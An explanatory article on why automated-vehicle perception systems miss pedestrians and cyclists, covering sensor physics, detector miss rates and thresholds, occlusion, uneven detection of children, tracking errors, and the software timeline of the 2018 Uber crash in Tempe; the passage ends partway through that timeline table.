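# Why automated vehicles miss pedestrians and cyclists, and how the people supervising them adapt

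## What the vehicle must see and who is watching it

Automated vehicles are cars and other road vehicles in which software does some or all of the steering, braking and accelerating. They depend on a perception system, the sensors and software that find, classify and track objects around the vehicle. Perception systems sometimes detect a pedestrian or cyclist too late or not at all. In most cars now sold with automated driving software, a human must then notice the failure and brake or steer. Engineers have mostly studied the failures. Human-factors researchers, many of whom use driving simulators, have done most of the research on how the supervising human responds and how that response changes once the person has learned where the system is weak.

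A car is travelling at 50 km/h along a city street, holding its lane and speed by itself while the driver supervises. Forty metres ahead, a cyclist is riding in the same lane at 15 km/h, and the perception system has not detected her. The dashboard still shows the automation as active, and the car neither chimes nor slows down. It will hit her rear wheel in about four seconds unless the driver brakes or steers.

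*Linking Behaviour and Perception to Evaluate Meaningful Human Control* (George, Suryana and colleagues, 2026) tested 24 drivers in a similar situation in a simulator at Delft University of Technology. The simulated car ran at a fixed 50 km/h on a two-lane rural road while software steered it past slower traffic. In every automated run, the software steered towards a motorcyclist as if it had failed to detect him. The drivers could not brake, so they could prevent the collision only by steering. They knew beforehand that the automation might lead them into a crash, and they were all between 23 and 36 years old. The experiment models the event well, but these conditions make it a poor guide to how often ordinary drivers would cope with it.

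### Vulnerable road users

A vulnerable road user is a person in traffic without a vehicle body around them, such as a pedestrian, cyclist, scooter rider, wheelchair user or motorcyclist. The European Union (2022) defines the group similarly in its vehicle-safety regulation, as all non-motorised road users, particularly cyclists and pedestrians, plus users of powered two-wheelers. The Delft motorcyclist therefore belongs to the group, although a motorcycle is larger and faster than a bicycle and may be easier or harder to detect.

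These people are singled out because they have no outer shield, as the Estonian terminology database Sõnaveeb puts it, and so run a greater risk of injury in any collision with a vehicle. Pedestrians and cyclists are also the least likely to injure anybody else. Failing to detect a car can kill too. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) investigated two crashes in 2024 in which a Ford Mustang Mach-E, steering itself at more than 70 mph (about 115 km/h), ran into stationary cars. According to NTSB's *Fatal Crashes Between Vehicles Operating in Hands-Free Partial Automation Mode* (2026), three people in the struck cars died and both Ford drivers escaped with minor injuries. At city speeds, hitting a car would often damage only the vehicles, whereas a cyclist's body would take the impact directly.

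There are also many such people to detect, and cars already kill a good number of them. Boele-Vos and Van Schagen's *Road safety thematic report* notes that about 2,000 cyclists died in EU traffic in 2022 and that motor vehicles were involved in around 70% of fatal cyclist crashes. Cyclists are the only group of road users in the EU whose deaths have not fallen significantly in a decade. CNA's *Inside one of Amsterdam's first supervised self-driving Teslas* reports that Dutch road deaths rose 6% to 759 in 2025, and that collisions of cars with cyclists and pedestrians accounted for the rise. These figures describe the traffic that automated vehicles are now entering, not the effect of automation. The CNA article follows a driver with his hands off the wheel among Amsterdam's cyclists in April 2026, the month the Dutch regulator approved Tesla's Full Self-Driving (Supervised), or FSD, which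 needs an attentive driver despite its name.

### Four arrangements, and who must catch a miss

The usual terms for driving automation come from *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2021), published by SAE International, an engineering society that publishes vehicle standards. It defines six levels. At Level 0 the human does all the driving. A Level 1 feature supports either steering or speed, and a Level 2 feature (partial automation) supports both, under constant human supervision. At Level 3 the system drives in limited conditions, and the human must resume steering, braking or both (a takeover) when the system requests it. At Level 4 the system drives in limited conditions and never requires a takeover, and Level 5 removes the limits on conditions. The level belongs to the feature in use, so one car can pass through several levels in one trip.

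Four arrangements matter for pedestrians and cyclists, and public discussion often runs them together.

Automatic emergency braking stops or slows a car by itself when it predicts a collision, but a person otherwise does the driving. SAE International leaves it outside the taxonomy of driving automation because it intervenes only for a moment and doesn't change the driver's role. The society's popular chart nevertheless lists it as an example of a Level 0 feature, as in SAE Update's *SAE J3016 Levels of Driving Automation* (2022). The driver is primarily responsible for watching the road and the software is a backup, so if the software misses a pedestrian, the driver should already have been braking. In the US, *Federal Motor Vehicle Safety Standards Automatic Emergency Braking Systems for Light Vehicles* (2024), from the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), requires the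 system, including pedestrian detection, on all new light vehicles by September 2029. However, *The Road Ahead for FMVSS 127* (Harris, Cheatum and Brown, 2026) describes litigation and a government freeze that leave carmakers unsure whether the rule will take effect and in what form.

In partial automation, the software steers and controls speed, and the driver has to catch whatever it misses. The NTSB specifies that this duty covers failures of the automation as well as hazards on the road. Newly Possible's *Driving Automation Definitions* summarizes the driver's role as "If you're expected to pay attention, you're still driving". In The Straits Times' *Tesla’s supervised self-driving system often misreads speed limits, Belgian safety group finds* (2026), a Flemish transport official likewise said that a driver using FSD "remains 100 per cent responsible".

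Automatic emergency braking sometimes serves as a third safeguard, behind the driver and the partial automation. On the Ford that the NTSB examined, the driver could switch emergency braking off and still engage the hands-free mode. Emergency braking detected pedestrians and cyclists only up to 50 mph, and it braked only when radar and camera data together gave high confidence in a hazard. In both fatal crashes, the recorders showed no braking or steering by the driver or the system before impact. In an ordinary car, emergency braking and partial automation largely have to share sensors, so the conditions that defeat one can easily defeat the other.

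A Level 4 automated driving system does the entire driving task within set conditions, including avoiding crashes. During testing, the developer may employ a trained safety operator to sit in the vehicle, supervise it and intervene. SAE International assigns levels by the role the system is designed to give the human, so an operator's presence does not turn a Level 4 system into a Level 2 one. In practice, though, the operator has the same task as a Level 2 driver, who must notice when the system misses a pedestrian or cyclist and step in, even though it handles most situations well. The operator differs from that driver in being trained for the task and having an employer who can set rules for the work.

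When a vehicle has no operator on board, nobody inside has a duty to watch the road, and a passenger in the back seat may have no brake pedal. If one sensor misses a pedestrian, another sensor or a later reading has to detect them in time, or the pedestrian has to get out of the way.

### From sensor to brake

Cameras, and in many vehicles radar and lidar (which measure distance with radio waves and laser light), record the scene many times a second. Detection software marks the parts of each recording that match a person, a bicycle or a car. Tracking software links these marks from one moment to the next to work out each object's speed and direction. Prediction software extends the track a few seconds ahead, estimating, for example, whether a cyclist will keep to the kerb or swing out round a parked van. Planning software chooses a path and a speed that stay clear of the predicted positions,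 and control software applies the brakes as needed to follow that plan. Each step takes a little time and relies on the output of the one before, so if the detection software misses a cyclist, the planning software does not account for them.

### Misses, false alarms and warnings

A miss occurs when the system does not report a person who is present, or reports them too late to act on. The Delft motorcyclist is a staged example. This definition excludes much bad driving near cyclists. In July 2026, the Belgian road-safety group Johanna.be tested FSD over about 400 km. *Study Finds that FSD Drives like a Homicidal Maniac Around Cyclists* (Landymore, 2026) reports that the supervising driver several times had to abort the car's attempts to overtake cyclists on streets where Belgian law forbids it. The car had presumably detected the cyclists it pulled out to pass, so the fault lay in its handling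 of the rules. The testers found it otherwise cautious and courteous around pedestrians and cyclists.

A false alarm occurs when the system reports an object that is not there or does not matter, and it can cause needless braking. *Chaos, fietsers en trams* (2026), an account in the Dutch magazine AutoWeek of a drive with FSD in and around Amsterdam, describes one. While joining the ring motorway, the Tesla tried to stop for ramp-metering lights that were not working. The motorist behind reacted in time and sounded the horn, and the tester pressed the accelerator to override the system.

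Requiring stronger evidence before a car brakes reduces false alarms from signs and bridges, but it also makes the car brake late, or not at all, for some real obstacles. Ford designed its adaptive cruise control, the part of the system that maintains speed and following distance, to ignore stationary vehicles when the car is travelling above 65 mph. The company said this was to avoid false alarms and sudden, needless braking in traffic. That rule concerned vehicles on fast roads, but anyone setting a threshold for detecting pedestrians faces the same tradeoff.

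An automated driving system does not always warn the driver of a problem. At an announced limit, the system detects a situation it cannot handle and asks the driver to take over. In a silent failure, it stays active and gives no warning. Nkusi, Schneider and colleagues (2026) included both in a simulator study in Munich, *Driver Adaptation to Partially Automated Driving in Urban Environments*. At announced limits, such as heavy rain or a two-lane left turn, a message and a sound told the driver to take over, and the automation switched off four seconds later. In the silent failure, the car drove towards a construction barricade in its lane without reacting or changing its display. Because the obstacle was a barricade, the experiment is more relevant to missing warnings than to failures to detect people.

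Silent failures also occur in real cars. Federal investigators reviewed nine FSD crashes in glare, airborne dust and similar conditions for NHTSA's *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2026). They concluded that the system had failed to recognise what was impairing its cameras, or had alerted the driver only immediately before impact. In further crashes from Tesla's files, FSD had lost track of a vehicle ahead or had never detected it. NHTSA opened the inquiry in October 2024 with four crashes, one of which killed a pedestrian, though a death in poor visibility does not by itself prove that FSD failed to detect the person. The agency has since moved to a deeper investigation, which focuses on the system's ability to detect its own degraded state and alert the driver with enough time to respond (NHTSA, 2026).

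Ford's 65 mph rule does not fit neatly under either term. The engineers knew of the limit, but the owner's manual did not specifically state it, and nothing in the rule makes the car warn the driver about a stationary vehicle it will not slow for. To the driver, that amounts to a silent failure.

### Time and distance

Time to collision is the gap to an object divided by the closing speed. For the cyclist in the opening example, the closing speed is 50 minus 15, or 35 km/h, which is 9.7 metres per second. The gap is 40 metres, so the time to collision is 4.1 seconds.

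Whether 4.1 seconds is enough depends on stopping distance. A car at speed v covers a distance vt during the delay t before the brakes take hold. It then slows at a steady rate a, which takes v/a seconds at an average speed of v/2 and so adds v²/2a. The total is

d = vt + v²/2a

With a delay of one second and firm braking at 7 m/s², a car at 50 km/h (13.9 m/s) travels 13.9 m before it begins to slow and 13.8 m while slowing, about 28 m in all. At 30 km/h (8.3 m/s), the two distances are 8.3 m and 5.0 m, about 13 m in all. If a pedestrian steps out 13.5 m ahead, the slower car stops just short, but the faster car hits the pedestrian at 50 km/h because it has not yet begun to brake.

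The one-second delay is a simplifying assumption. It has to cover recognising the danger and building up brake pressure, and a driver who has been letting the car drive may well need longer. Braking is also weaker on a wet road.

A car can stop for a stationary object only if the time to collision is at least the stopping distance divided by the speed, which is 2.0 seconds at 50 km/h and 1.6 seconds at 30 km/h. Nkusi and colleagues' threshold for a critical situation, anything below 1.5 seconds, is consistent with these figures. Their barricade was 5.8 seconds away at 30 km/h when the failure first became perceptible, so a driver with a one-second delay had roughly four seconds to notice it. Drivers often have less time on city streets, because occlusion, the hiding of all or part of a person behind another object, can keep a pedestrian out of view until much of that time has passed.

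At motorway speed, most of the stopping distance comes from the braking term, which grows with the square of the speed. On the assumptions above, a car travelling at 112 km/h needs about 100 m to stop. In October 2026 a Tesla at that speed killed a man who was crossing a Californian freeway at night; its driver said that FSD was on. According to the highway patrol's account in NDTV's *Tesla In Full Self-Driving Mode Hits And Kills Elderly Man*, the car braked and steered left before it struck him, so this was not simply a failure to detect him. The account does not settle whether the driver or the software acted.

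The driver needs less distance to avoid hitting the cyclist, because the car only has to slow to her speed. With the closing speed in place of v, the formula gives 16.5 m, which leaves the driver about 2.4 seconds to notice that the car is not slowing. A driver monitoring system, which tracks the driver's gaze or hands and warns when attention leaves the road, may not help within that time. Ford's system and the one in the Munich simulator both allowed a single five-second glance away before the first alert. A driver who looked down at a phone when the cyclist was 40 m ahead would hit her almost a second before the warning.

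## Why sensors and detectors miss people

A perception system misses a person when too little light, laser or radio energy from that person reaches its sensors, or when its software fails to recognise the person in the data. These causes tend to occur together because someone who is far away, in the dark or half behind a parked van gives the sensors a weak signal, and detection software makes most of its mistakes on weak signals.

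### Cameras

A camera records the light that happens to come from the scene, and the software can work only with the pixels a person covers. Consider a camera whose image is 1,920 pixels wide and spans 60 degrees. Its focal length, measured in pixels, is

f = (1,920/2) / tan 30° ≈ 1,663

In a camera image, an object of height H at distance d is about fH/d pixels tall, where f is the camera's focal length in pixels. A person 1.7 m tall covers 94 pixels at 30 m, 57 at 50 m and 28 at 100 m. A car at 112 km/h needs about 100 m to stop, so to stop in time it has to recognise a pedestrian who is only 28 pixels tall in the image. A child 1.1 m tall covers 61 pixels at 30 m, the same as an adult at 46 m. Most of the usable image of a cyclist is the rider, because a frame tube 3 cm thick is only one pixel wide at 50 m.

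Darkness weakens this signal further. Light from headlamps spreads out, so a person twice as far away receives about a quarter as much of it. The camera can compensate by exposing each image for longer, which blurs anything that moves, or by amplifying the signal, which also amplifies the noise. Li, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Bias Behind the Wheel*, ran eight published pedestrian detectors on street images from four datasets. On average, the detectors missed 18.8% of adults by day and 37.7% at night. Darkness made the task harder for all of them, but the size of the effect varied widely with the software. Faster R-CNN's miss rate rose from 4.5% to 7.3%, while CSP's rose from 28.6% to 63.4%.

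*ADAS Vision Risk Assessment* (Cummings, Bauchwitz and Kang, 2022) explains that direct sun can saturate a camera's pixels. A saturated pixel stores the same maximum value for a bright sky and for a pale coat in front of it, so the coat's outline is lost and software cannot recover it. Glare can also make visual perception algorithms detect objects that aren't there, and the paper cites earlier work in which it led to false-positive rates of up to 16%. Rain lowers the contrast of distant people, and drops on the windscreen can blur near ones.

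### Lidar and radar

Lidar sends out laser pulses and times their reflections, so it works without daylight. At long range, however, few pulses hit a person. If neighbouring pulses are 0.2 degrees apart in both directions, they land 17 cm apart at 50 m and 35 cm apart at 100 m. A person 1.7 m tall and 0.5 m wide returns about 28 points at 50 m but about 7 at 100 m, because doubling the distance halves the number of points in both height and width. A cyclist seen from the side is longer than a pedestrian, but many pulses pass between the spokes and through the frame.

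Each reflection also weakens with distance and with darker clothing. Rain scatters the light on the way out and on the way back. If rain removed 10% of the light every 50 m (an illustrative figure), light making the 200 m round trip to a person 100 m away would return at 0.9⁴, or 66%, of its dry-weather strength. Raindrops and road spray near the sensor can also reflect pulses, creating points where there is nothing solid.

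Radar copes better with darkness and rain, but people reflect it poorly. An echo's power is proportional to σ/d⁴, where d is the distance to the target and σ is the target's radar cross-section, the size of an idealised reflector that would return the same echo. The cross-section depends largely on the target's shape and material. *Doppler-Resilient 802.11ad-Based Ultra-Short Range Automotive Joint Radar-Communications System* (2019) simulates a car as 56 metal plates, a bicycle frame as nine metal cylinders and a pedestrian as 21 ellipsoids with a sphere for a head. A metal plate facing the radar sends much of the energy straight back, whereas a rounded body scatters it in many directions.

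Suppose, for illustration, that σ is 1 m² for a pedestrian, 2 m² for a bicycle and 100 m² for a car. Because the echo weakens with the fourth power of distance, a car at 100 m would give the same echo as a bicycle at 38 m or a pedestrian at 32 m. Real cross-sections change with the angle of view and the frequency. *Frequency-responsive RCS characteristics and scaling implications for ISAC development* (2025) maps them by angle for a pedestrian and a car, at frequencies from 10 to about 30 GHz. Those maps do not transfer directly to car radars working at 77 GHz. In *Polarimetric Radar Cross-Sections of Pedestrians at Automotive Radar Frequencies*, Deep, Held and colleagues (2019) simulated 77 GHz echoes from moving pedestrians and compared them with recordings from an automotive radar. The error was below 10%, which is good enough for testing software against simulated people.

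Radar also separates neighbouring objects badly. The width of its beam, in radians, is roughly the wavelength divided by the width of the antenna. At 77 GHz the wavelength is 3.9 mm, so an antenna 10 cm across has a beam about 2 m wide at 50 m. The much stronger echo of a parked car can hide a pedestrian beside it. Radar can still pick out an object that moves towards or away from it, because motion shifts the frequency of the echo. But apart from their swinging arms and legs, someone walking straight across the road approaches the vehicle at almost the same speed as stationary objects do. Software that ignores stationary objects to avoid braking for signs and bridges may therefore ignore that person too.

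### From a signal to a decision

A modern detector is a neural network trained on images in which people have marked the pedestrians, cars and other objects. For each object it finds in a new image, it outputs a rectangle around the object, a category and a confidence score, which Fraunhofer's *Reliable detection of pedestrians in road traffic* describes as a measure of how likely the category is to be correct. Engineers set a threshold for this score, and the system discards rectangles that score below it. For example, it would keep a rectangle marked "pedestrian, 0.4" if the threshold were 0.25, but discard it if the threshold were 0.5.

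Researchers measure the result as a miss rate:

miss rate = missed people / (missed people + detected people)

A person usually counts as detected if the rectangle the system draws around them and the correct one overlap by at least half of the total area they cover together. In *Beyond Overall Accuracy*, Khoshkdahan, Akbari and colleagues (2025) measured miss rates for eight detectors at four thresholds, using 194,909 pedestrians at least 60 pixels tall in 34,720 images from 31 European cities. The table gives the miss rates, in per cent, for five of the detectors.

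| Detector | Threshold 0 | 0.25 | 0.5 | 0.75 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cascade R-CNN | 1.2 | 5.6 | 8.1 | 10.8 |
| F2DNet | 3.6 | 11.4 | 20.1 | 39.5 |
| YOLOv12-X | 5.5 | 18.9 | 27.5 | 51.3 |
| YOLOv12-S | 5.9 | 19.8 | 31.3 | 62.0 |
| CSP | 12.6 | 25.1 | 35.8 | 52.2 |

The detectors did output most of the people missed at the 0.75 score threshold, but with lower scores. Raising the threshold from its lowest value to its highest made YOLOv12-S discard more than half of all the pedestrians in the images. Scores are also not comparable between detectors, since 0.75 is a lenient threshold for Cascade R-CNN and a strict one for YOLOv12-S.

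Engineers could avoid most of these misses by keeping every rectangle, but the car would then have to respond to many objects that do not exist. Feifel, Franke and colleagues (2022) measured this trade-off in *Revisiting the Evaluation of Deep Neural Networks for Pedestrian Detection*. They trained 44 detectors on CityPersons, a set of street images, and measured how low each detector's threshold had to be for it to find every clearly visible pedestrian within about 22 m, the distance they calculated an automated car needs to brake from 30 km/h on a slippery road. Thirty-seven detectors found all 348 such pedestrians, but the other seven missed at least one even at a threshold of 0.01.

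At those settings the detectors also produced what Feifel and colleagues call ghost detections, rectangles unrelated to any pedestrian. The best detector on this measure produced 0.48 per image, which would be almost five a second from a camera taking ten images a second. Not all of these would cause needless braking, because tracking software can drop ghosts that do not recur in the next images, and many would lie outside the car's path. But the output of a detector set to miss nobody nearby needs a good deal of filtering before the car can act on it.

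How low the threshold should be depends on the harm at stake. Let p be the probability that a rectangle really contains a person in the car's path, M the harm from failing to brake for that person and F the harm from braking for nothing. Braking is the better choice when pM > (1 − p)F, that is, when

p > F / (F + M)

If a miss is 99 times as harmful as a needless stop, the car should brake whenever p exceeds 1%. But about 99 out of 100 rectangles just above that threshold would be false alarms. The motorist behind has to react to each needless stop, as one did on the Amsterdam ring motorway, and the harm of such a stop, F, grows with speed and traffic. The confidence score is also only a rough substitute for p, as the differences in the table suggest.

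### Hidden bodies and awkward poses

Occlusion removes signal before any software processes it. If a parked car hides the lower 0.9 m of an adult 30 m away, 44 of the adult's 94 pixels remain visible. Only the top 20 cm of a 1.1 m child behind the same car would be visible, or 11 pixels. At 50 m, the lidar in the earlier example would put about two points on that child.

*Occlusion for Free* (Onyenweaku, Adele and colleagues, 2026) reports that its detector missed 3% of fully visible pedestrians and 27% of largely occluded ones on KITTI, a public benchmark recorded on German roads. The occluded pedestrians were also farther away on average (16.9 m against 13.2 m), so distance may account for a little of the difference.

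Even when the system detects an occluded person, it may misjudge the distance. Software can estimate distance from a person's height in pixels by inverting the earlier formula, or use a second network that estimates the depth of each part of the image. In one KITTI scene, the height of a partly hidden pedestrian implied a distance of 20.8 m, while the depth estimate was 13.6 m because it had picked up the object in front. Onyenweaku and colleagues use the difference between the two estimates as a sign of occlusion. Given one heavily occluded and one visible pedestrian, their method identifies the occluded one about 91% of the time. A car could use this signal to slow down or widen its margin, but not for the 27% whom the detector never finds.

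Miss rates also depend on which part of the body is hidden. At a threshold of 0.25, Khoshkdahan and colleagues found that miss rates were on average 21.1 percentage points higher when a lower-body joint (hip, knee or ankle) was hidden than when it was visible. The difference was 12.2 percentage points for arm and shoulder joints and 4.7 for points on the head. These figures cannot be added together, because whatever hides a knee usually hides the ankle too.

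With almost 200,000 people in the sample, even a trivial difference is statistically significant. Khoshkdahan and colleagues therefore also report Cohen's h, which does not grow with sample size. For two miss rates p₁ and p₂ it is

h = 2(arcsin √p₁ − arcsin √p₂)

Hidden knees and ankles had an average effect size (h) of about 0.55. By the usual rule of thumb, 0.2 is a small effect and 0.5 is a medium one. For Cascade R-CNN, h was about 0.28, so a better detector halves the effect but does not remove it.

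Part of the lower-body effect may come from the scoring. The correct rectangle covers the whole person, including the hidden part. A tight rectangle around the visible upper 45% of a pedestrian therefore fails the overlap test and counts as a miss, though a car might well have braked for it. The results for YOLOv12-S fit this explanation. Its gap for hidden knees and ankles was about 33 points as a general-purpose detector. After extra training on CityPersons, whose rectangles also span the whole body, the gap fell to about 21 points, even though the overall miss rate rose from 19.8% to 22.9%. The training may also have made it better at recognising half-hidden people.

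Pose had much weaker effects. The detectors missed people standing with their legs together 6.8 percentage points more often than people with their legs apart or bent (h = 0.16). They missed people seen from the side 6.3 points more often than people seen from behind (h = 0.15) and 3.0 points more often than people facing the car (h = 0.07). Straight elbows raised the miss rate by 4.9 points (h = 0.12). All of these differences are below the usual threshold for a small effect, and YOLOv12-X missed people facing the car slightly more often than people seen from the side. The overall pattern is still unfortunate, because a pedestrian seen from the side is often crossing the road, and one with legs together may be about to. The differences kept the same direction when Khoshkdahan and colleagues repeated the analysis on people more than 110 pixels tall, so small pedestrians did not cause them.

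### Rare shapes and unfamiliar streets

A detector learns what people look like from its training images, so it has fewer relevant examples for anyone who looks different from most people in those images. Wheelchair users, cargo bike riders and scooter riders all have uncommon outlines, and each also presents one of the difficulties described above. A wheelchair user sits lower than a standing adult, and the chair partly hides their legs. A cargo bike rider may sit behind a large box, and a scooter rider stands with legs together while moving as fast as a cyclist.

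Direct evidence on these groups is thin, partly because there are few images to test with. *Thermal Detection of People with Mobility Restrictions for Barrier Reduction* (2025) describes one dataset of more than 17,000 images that includes people with wheelchairs, crutches and walking frames, but it was recorded indoors, in places such as hospitals. Another dataset, with 5,819 images, also includes walking sticks and mobility scooters. *Benchmarking Deep Learning Models for Wheelchair Configuration Classification* (2026) notes that wheelchairs vary in appearance, and tests classifiers on 467 photographs of them. It aims to help automated vehicles accommodate wheelchair passengers, so it gives no miss rate for wheelchair users crossing the road.

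The effect of unfamiliar surroundings is easier to measure. Onyenweaku and colleagues tested a detector trained on KITTI on 350 images from Lagos, Nigeria, that they had labelled themselves. Its average precision, a score from 0 to 1 that rises as a detector finds more people with fewer false alarms, fell from 0.88 on KITTI to 0.45. A detector trained on CityPersons scored 0.74 on the same Lagos images, so the training data must explain the gap between the two detectors. The variety of people in that data may not be the reason, because the two training sets also differ in size, crowding, camera and labelling method.

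Covering parts of the training images to imitate occlusion helped detectors only a little. In tests by Onyenweaku and colleagues, it raised average precision by 0.041 on the hardest KITTI cases and brought no improvement on CityPersons.

### Children and skin tone

The evidence of uneven detection is strongest for children. The eight detectors that Li and colleagues tested missed 43.9% of children and 23.8% of adults. All eight did worse on children, and the difference was statistically significant in 30 of the 32 combinations of detector and dataset. The sample contained only pedestrians at least 50 pixels tall with little or no occlusion, so children hidden behind parked cars do not explain the gap. At night the detectors missed 63.2% of children.

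Only 591 of the 20,115 people with an age label were children, and just 68 of those children came from the dedicated night dataset, so the night figure is less reliable. Khoshkdahan and colleagues cite an earlier study in which detectors missed children 1.3 to 1.4 times as often as adults, while Li and colleagues' results give a ratio of about 1.8.

Li and colleagues attribute the gap to children's smaller size in the image, since the rectangles around children and around missed pedestrians both tend to be small. This fits the pixel arithmetic but does not prove that size is the cause. Comparing children with adults of the same pixel height would show whether something else contributes, such as a shortage of children in the training data. *Comparison Of Deep Object Detectors On A New Vulnerable Pedestrian Dataset* (2022) introduces a dataset intended to correct that shortage for children,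 elderly people and disabled people.

The findings on skin tone conflict. Wilson, Hoffman and Morgenstern raised the question in *Predictive Inequity in Object Detection* (2019), using two general-purpose detectors and one dataset. Khoshkdahan and colleagues summarise the result as 2.8% lower precision for darker-skinned people in low light. In August 2023, King's College London announced an early version of the study by Li and colleagues under the headline *Driverless cars worse at detecting children and darker-skinned pedestrians say scientists*.

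The later version of that study does not support the headline on skin tone. The detectors missed 30.2% of light-skinned and 29.7% of dark-skinned pedestrians, which is not a significant difference. Three of the four general-purpose detectors missed light-skinned pedestrians significantly more often, by 2.2 to 3.9 points. The overall difference was not significant at night either. With 789 dark-skinned pedestrians in the sample, all from one American dataset, a modest disadvantage in particular conditions could have gone unnoticed. The differences the study did find were all far smaller than the 20-point gap for children.

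The detectors missed men and women at similar rates by day. At night they missed 36.6% of women and 33.2% of men, and the gap was significant for six of the eight detectors.

These tests ran published research models on single images. A carmaker's detector is trained on different data and gets many images of the same person as the car approaches. Its miss rates may be far lower, but outsiders cannot check whether the gap between its miss rates for children and adults is also smaller.

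### What an average score leaves out

Developers usually compare pedestrian detectors by a single number. For CityPersons it is the log-average miss rate, which combines the miss rates at nine settings, from one false detection per hundred images to one per image:

log-average miss rate = exp[(1/9) Σ ln(miss rateᵢ)]

The standard test includes only pedestrians who are at least 50 pixels tall and at least 65% visible. F2DNet, a detector from 2022, has a miss rate of 8.7% on that test and 32.6% on pedestrians who are less than 65% visible. For CSP, another detector, the rates are 11.0% and 49.3%. The standard result therefore doesn't show how often these detectors miss people who are partly hidden, such as those stepping out from behind something.

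The height limit also excludes distant pedestrians. With the camera in the earlier example, a 1.7 m adult falls below 50 pixels at about 57 m. A score on this test is therefore of little use for judging a car at motorway speed, which has to react much earlier.

Feifel and colleagues found that, of the clearly visible pedestrians the standard test counts in the CityPersons test images, 1,269 were in the background and only 348 were within braking distance. Background pedestrians therefore dominate the standard score, so a detector can rank higher by finding more people far down the pavement. In their tests, the detector with the best standard score was not clearly better than a lower-ranked one at finding nearby pedestrians without ghost detections. The standard test can even leave out a pedestrian directly in front of the car if something hides enough of the body.

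Averaging over different kinds of road user hides even more. In a hypothetical test with 900 cars, 80 pedestrians and 20 cyclists, a detector could miss 2% of the cars, 10% of the pedestrians and 25% of the cyclists and still find 96.9% of all the objects. Real benchmarks often report each class separately for this reason. The main studies above, however, scored only pedestrians, so none of their miss rates can be applied to cyclists.

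According to Fraunhofer, safety engineers normally expect a pedestrian detection rate above 99%, which current networks do not reach. Its researchers suggest defining the conditions under which a detector is good enough, for example when pedestrians are between 50 cm and 2.5 m tall, between 3 and 50 m away and less than half hidden. Stating these limits is more honest than giving an average detection rate, but people outside them still use the road, so the car has to slow down where they may appear, or someone else has to watch for them.

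### Cameras alone or several sensors

Some cars, including Tesla's, drive with cameras alone. The most obvious argument for this is cost, and Onyenweaku and colleagues call the camera the cheapest way for a robot to sense its surroundings. Cameras also capture more detail than lidar. At 100 m, the example camera puts about 235 pixels on a pedestrian, while the example lidar returns 7 points. Cameras can also record colour, brake lights and the direction of a person's gaze, which lidar and radar do not.

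Extra depth information does not always help, either. Onyenweaku and colleagues' detector found fewer people when they added a depth map to its input. Software had estimated that map from the same camera image, so it contained no new measurement. The result is evidence against adding estimated depth in this way, but not against lidar, which the researchers still treat as the reference for accuracy.

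The case for combining sensors is that they fail in different conditions. Darkness barely affects lidar or radar, and glare that blinds a camera does not affect radar. Cummings and colleagues cite a 2019 estimate that pedestrian detection by cameras alone could prevent at most 30% of otherwise preventable pedestrian deaths, and note that about 75% of pedestrian deaths happen at night. The 30% figure is an estimate of what the technology could do, not a count of crashes avoided by cars with different sensors. Federal investigators also reviewed nine FSD crashes in poor visibility, which show a weakness of one camera-only system. Estimating how many of those crashes lidar or radar would have prevented would require crash rates for comparable cars with those sensors in the same conditions.

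How much a second sensor helps also depends on how the software combines the two. The KITTI miss rates are 3% for visible pedestrians and 27% for largely occluded ones. If a second sensor had the same rates and failed independently, a car that braked when either sensor reported a person would miss 0.09% of visible pedestrians and 7.3% of occluded ones. A car that braked only when both did would miss 5.9% and 47%, more than with the camera alone. But requiring agreement reduces false alarms. If each sensor raised one in 1% of empty scenes, the rate would be about 2% when either sensor was enough and 0.01% when both had to agree.

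The emergency braking system on the Ford that the NTSB examined came closer to requiring its sensors to agree before it braked, which reduced needless stops but caused it to miss more hazards.

The assumption of independence is also optimistic. A parked van blocks visible light, laser pulses and much of a radar beam. When the van hides a child from every sensor on the car, a second or third sensor in the same place adds almost nothing until the child steps out.

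## How a detected person is lost before the car brakes

After the sensors register a pedestrian or cyclist, the software can still lose that person while tracking them, classifying them, predicting their path or deciding whether to brake.

### Tracks, classes and paths

Tracking software keeps a record, called a track, of the position and speed of each object around the vehicle. When new detections arrive, often about ten times a second, the software first moves every track to where its object should now be. It then matches each detection to the nearest track within some maximum distance and uses the detection to correct that track. If a detection matches no track, the software starts a new one. It keeps moving any unmatched track at its last known speed for a while, then deletes it.

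To filter out ghost detections, a tracker may require several detections in a row before it passes on a new track. If it requires three, then at the KITTI miss rates of 3% for visible pedestrians and 27% for largely occluded ones, it would confirm 91% of the visible pedestrians in the first three images (0.97³) but only 39% of the occluded ones (0.73³). This assumes misses are independent from one image to the next, which is optimistic for someone who stays hidden behind a parked car.

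The software works out speed and direction from the track's history. If each measured position is off by about 20 cm, the distance between two positions is off by about 28 cm. If the positions are a tenth of a second apart, the speed estimate is off by 2.8 m/s, twice walking speed. If they are one second apart, it is off by only 0.28 m/s, which is small enough to distinguish a person walking into the road from a post beside it. A tracker that loses its history has to wait before it can make that distinction again.

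Prediction software uses an object's class, along with its history, to predict its path. It may predict, for instance, that a car will follow its lane and that a pedestrian at a crossing will cross. A wrong class can therefore produce a wrong path even when every measured position is correct. If the predicted path stays clear of the automated vehicle's, the planning software has no reason to brake.

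### Tempe, 18 March 2018

The best-documented case is the death of a 49-year-old woman in Tempe, Arizona. A test vehicle from Uber's self-driving unit struck her as she pushed a bicycle across a dry, street-lit road, away from any crosswalk. The vehicle, a Volvo XC90, had lidar, radar and cameras, none of which reported a fault. NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019) reconstructs what the vehicle's software recorded.

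That software could classify an object as a vehicle, a pedestrian, a bicycle or "other". It assigned most classes a goal, such as following the traffic in their lane, but assigned none to "other" objects and treated them as stationary. Whenever an object's class changed, the software ignored all its earlier positions when predicting its path.

The woman was walking from the car's left to its right. The table follows the software's output, with speeds converted to km/h.

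| Seconds before impact | Speed | Class | Predicted path | History |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | 71 | Vehicle (radar) | None; clear of the car | First detection; radar estimates speed |
| 5.2 | 72 | Other (lidar) | Stationary; clear of the car | None; treated as a new object |
| 4.2 | 72 | Vehicle | Stationary; clear of the car | Discarded |
| 3.9 | 72 | Vehicle | Along the next lane to the left | Building up again |
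| 3.8 to 2.7 | 72 | Alternates between vehicle and other | Alternates between stationary and the next lane | Discarded at each change |
| 2.6 | 72 | Bicycle | Stationary; clear of the car | Discarded |
| 2.5 | 72 | Bicycle | Along the next lane to the left | Building up again |
| 1.5 | 70 | Other | Stationary; partly in the car's lane | Discarded |
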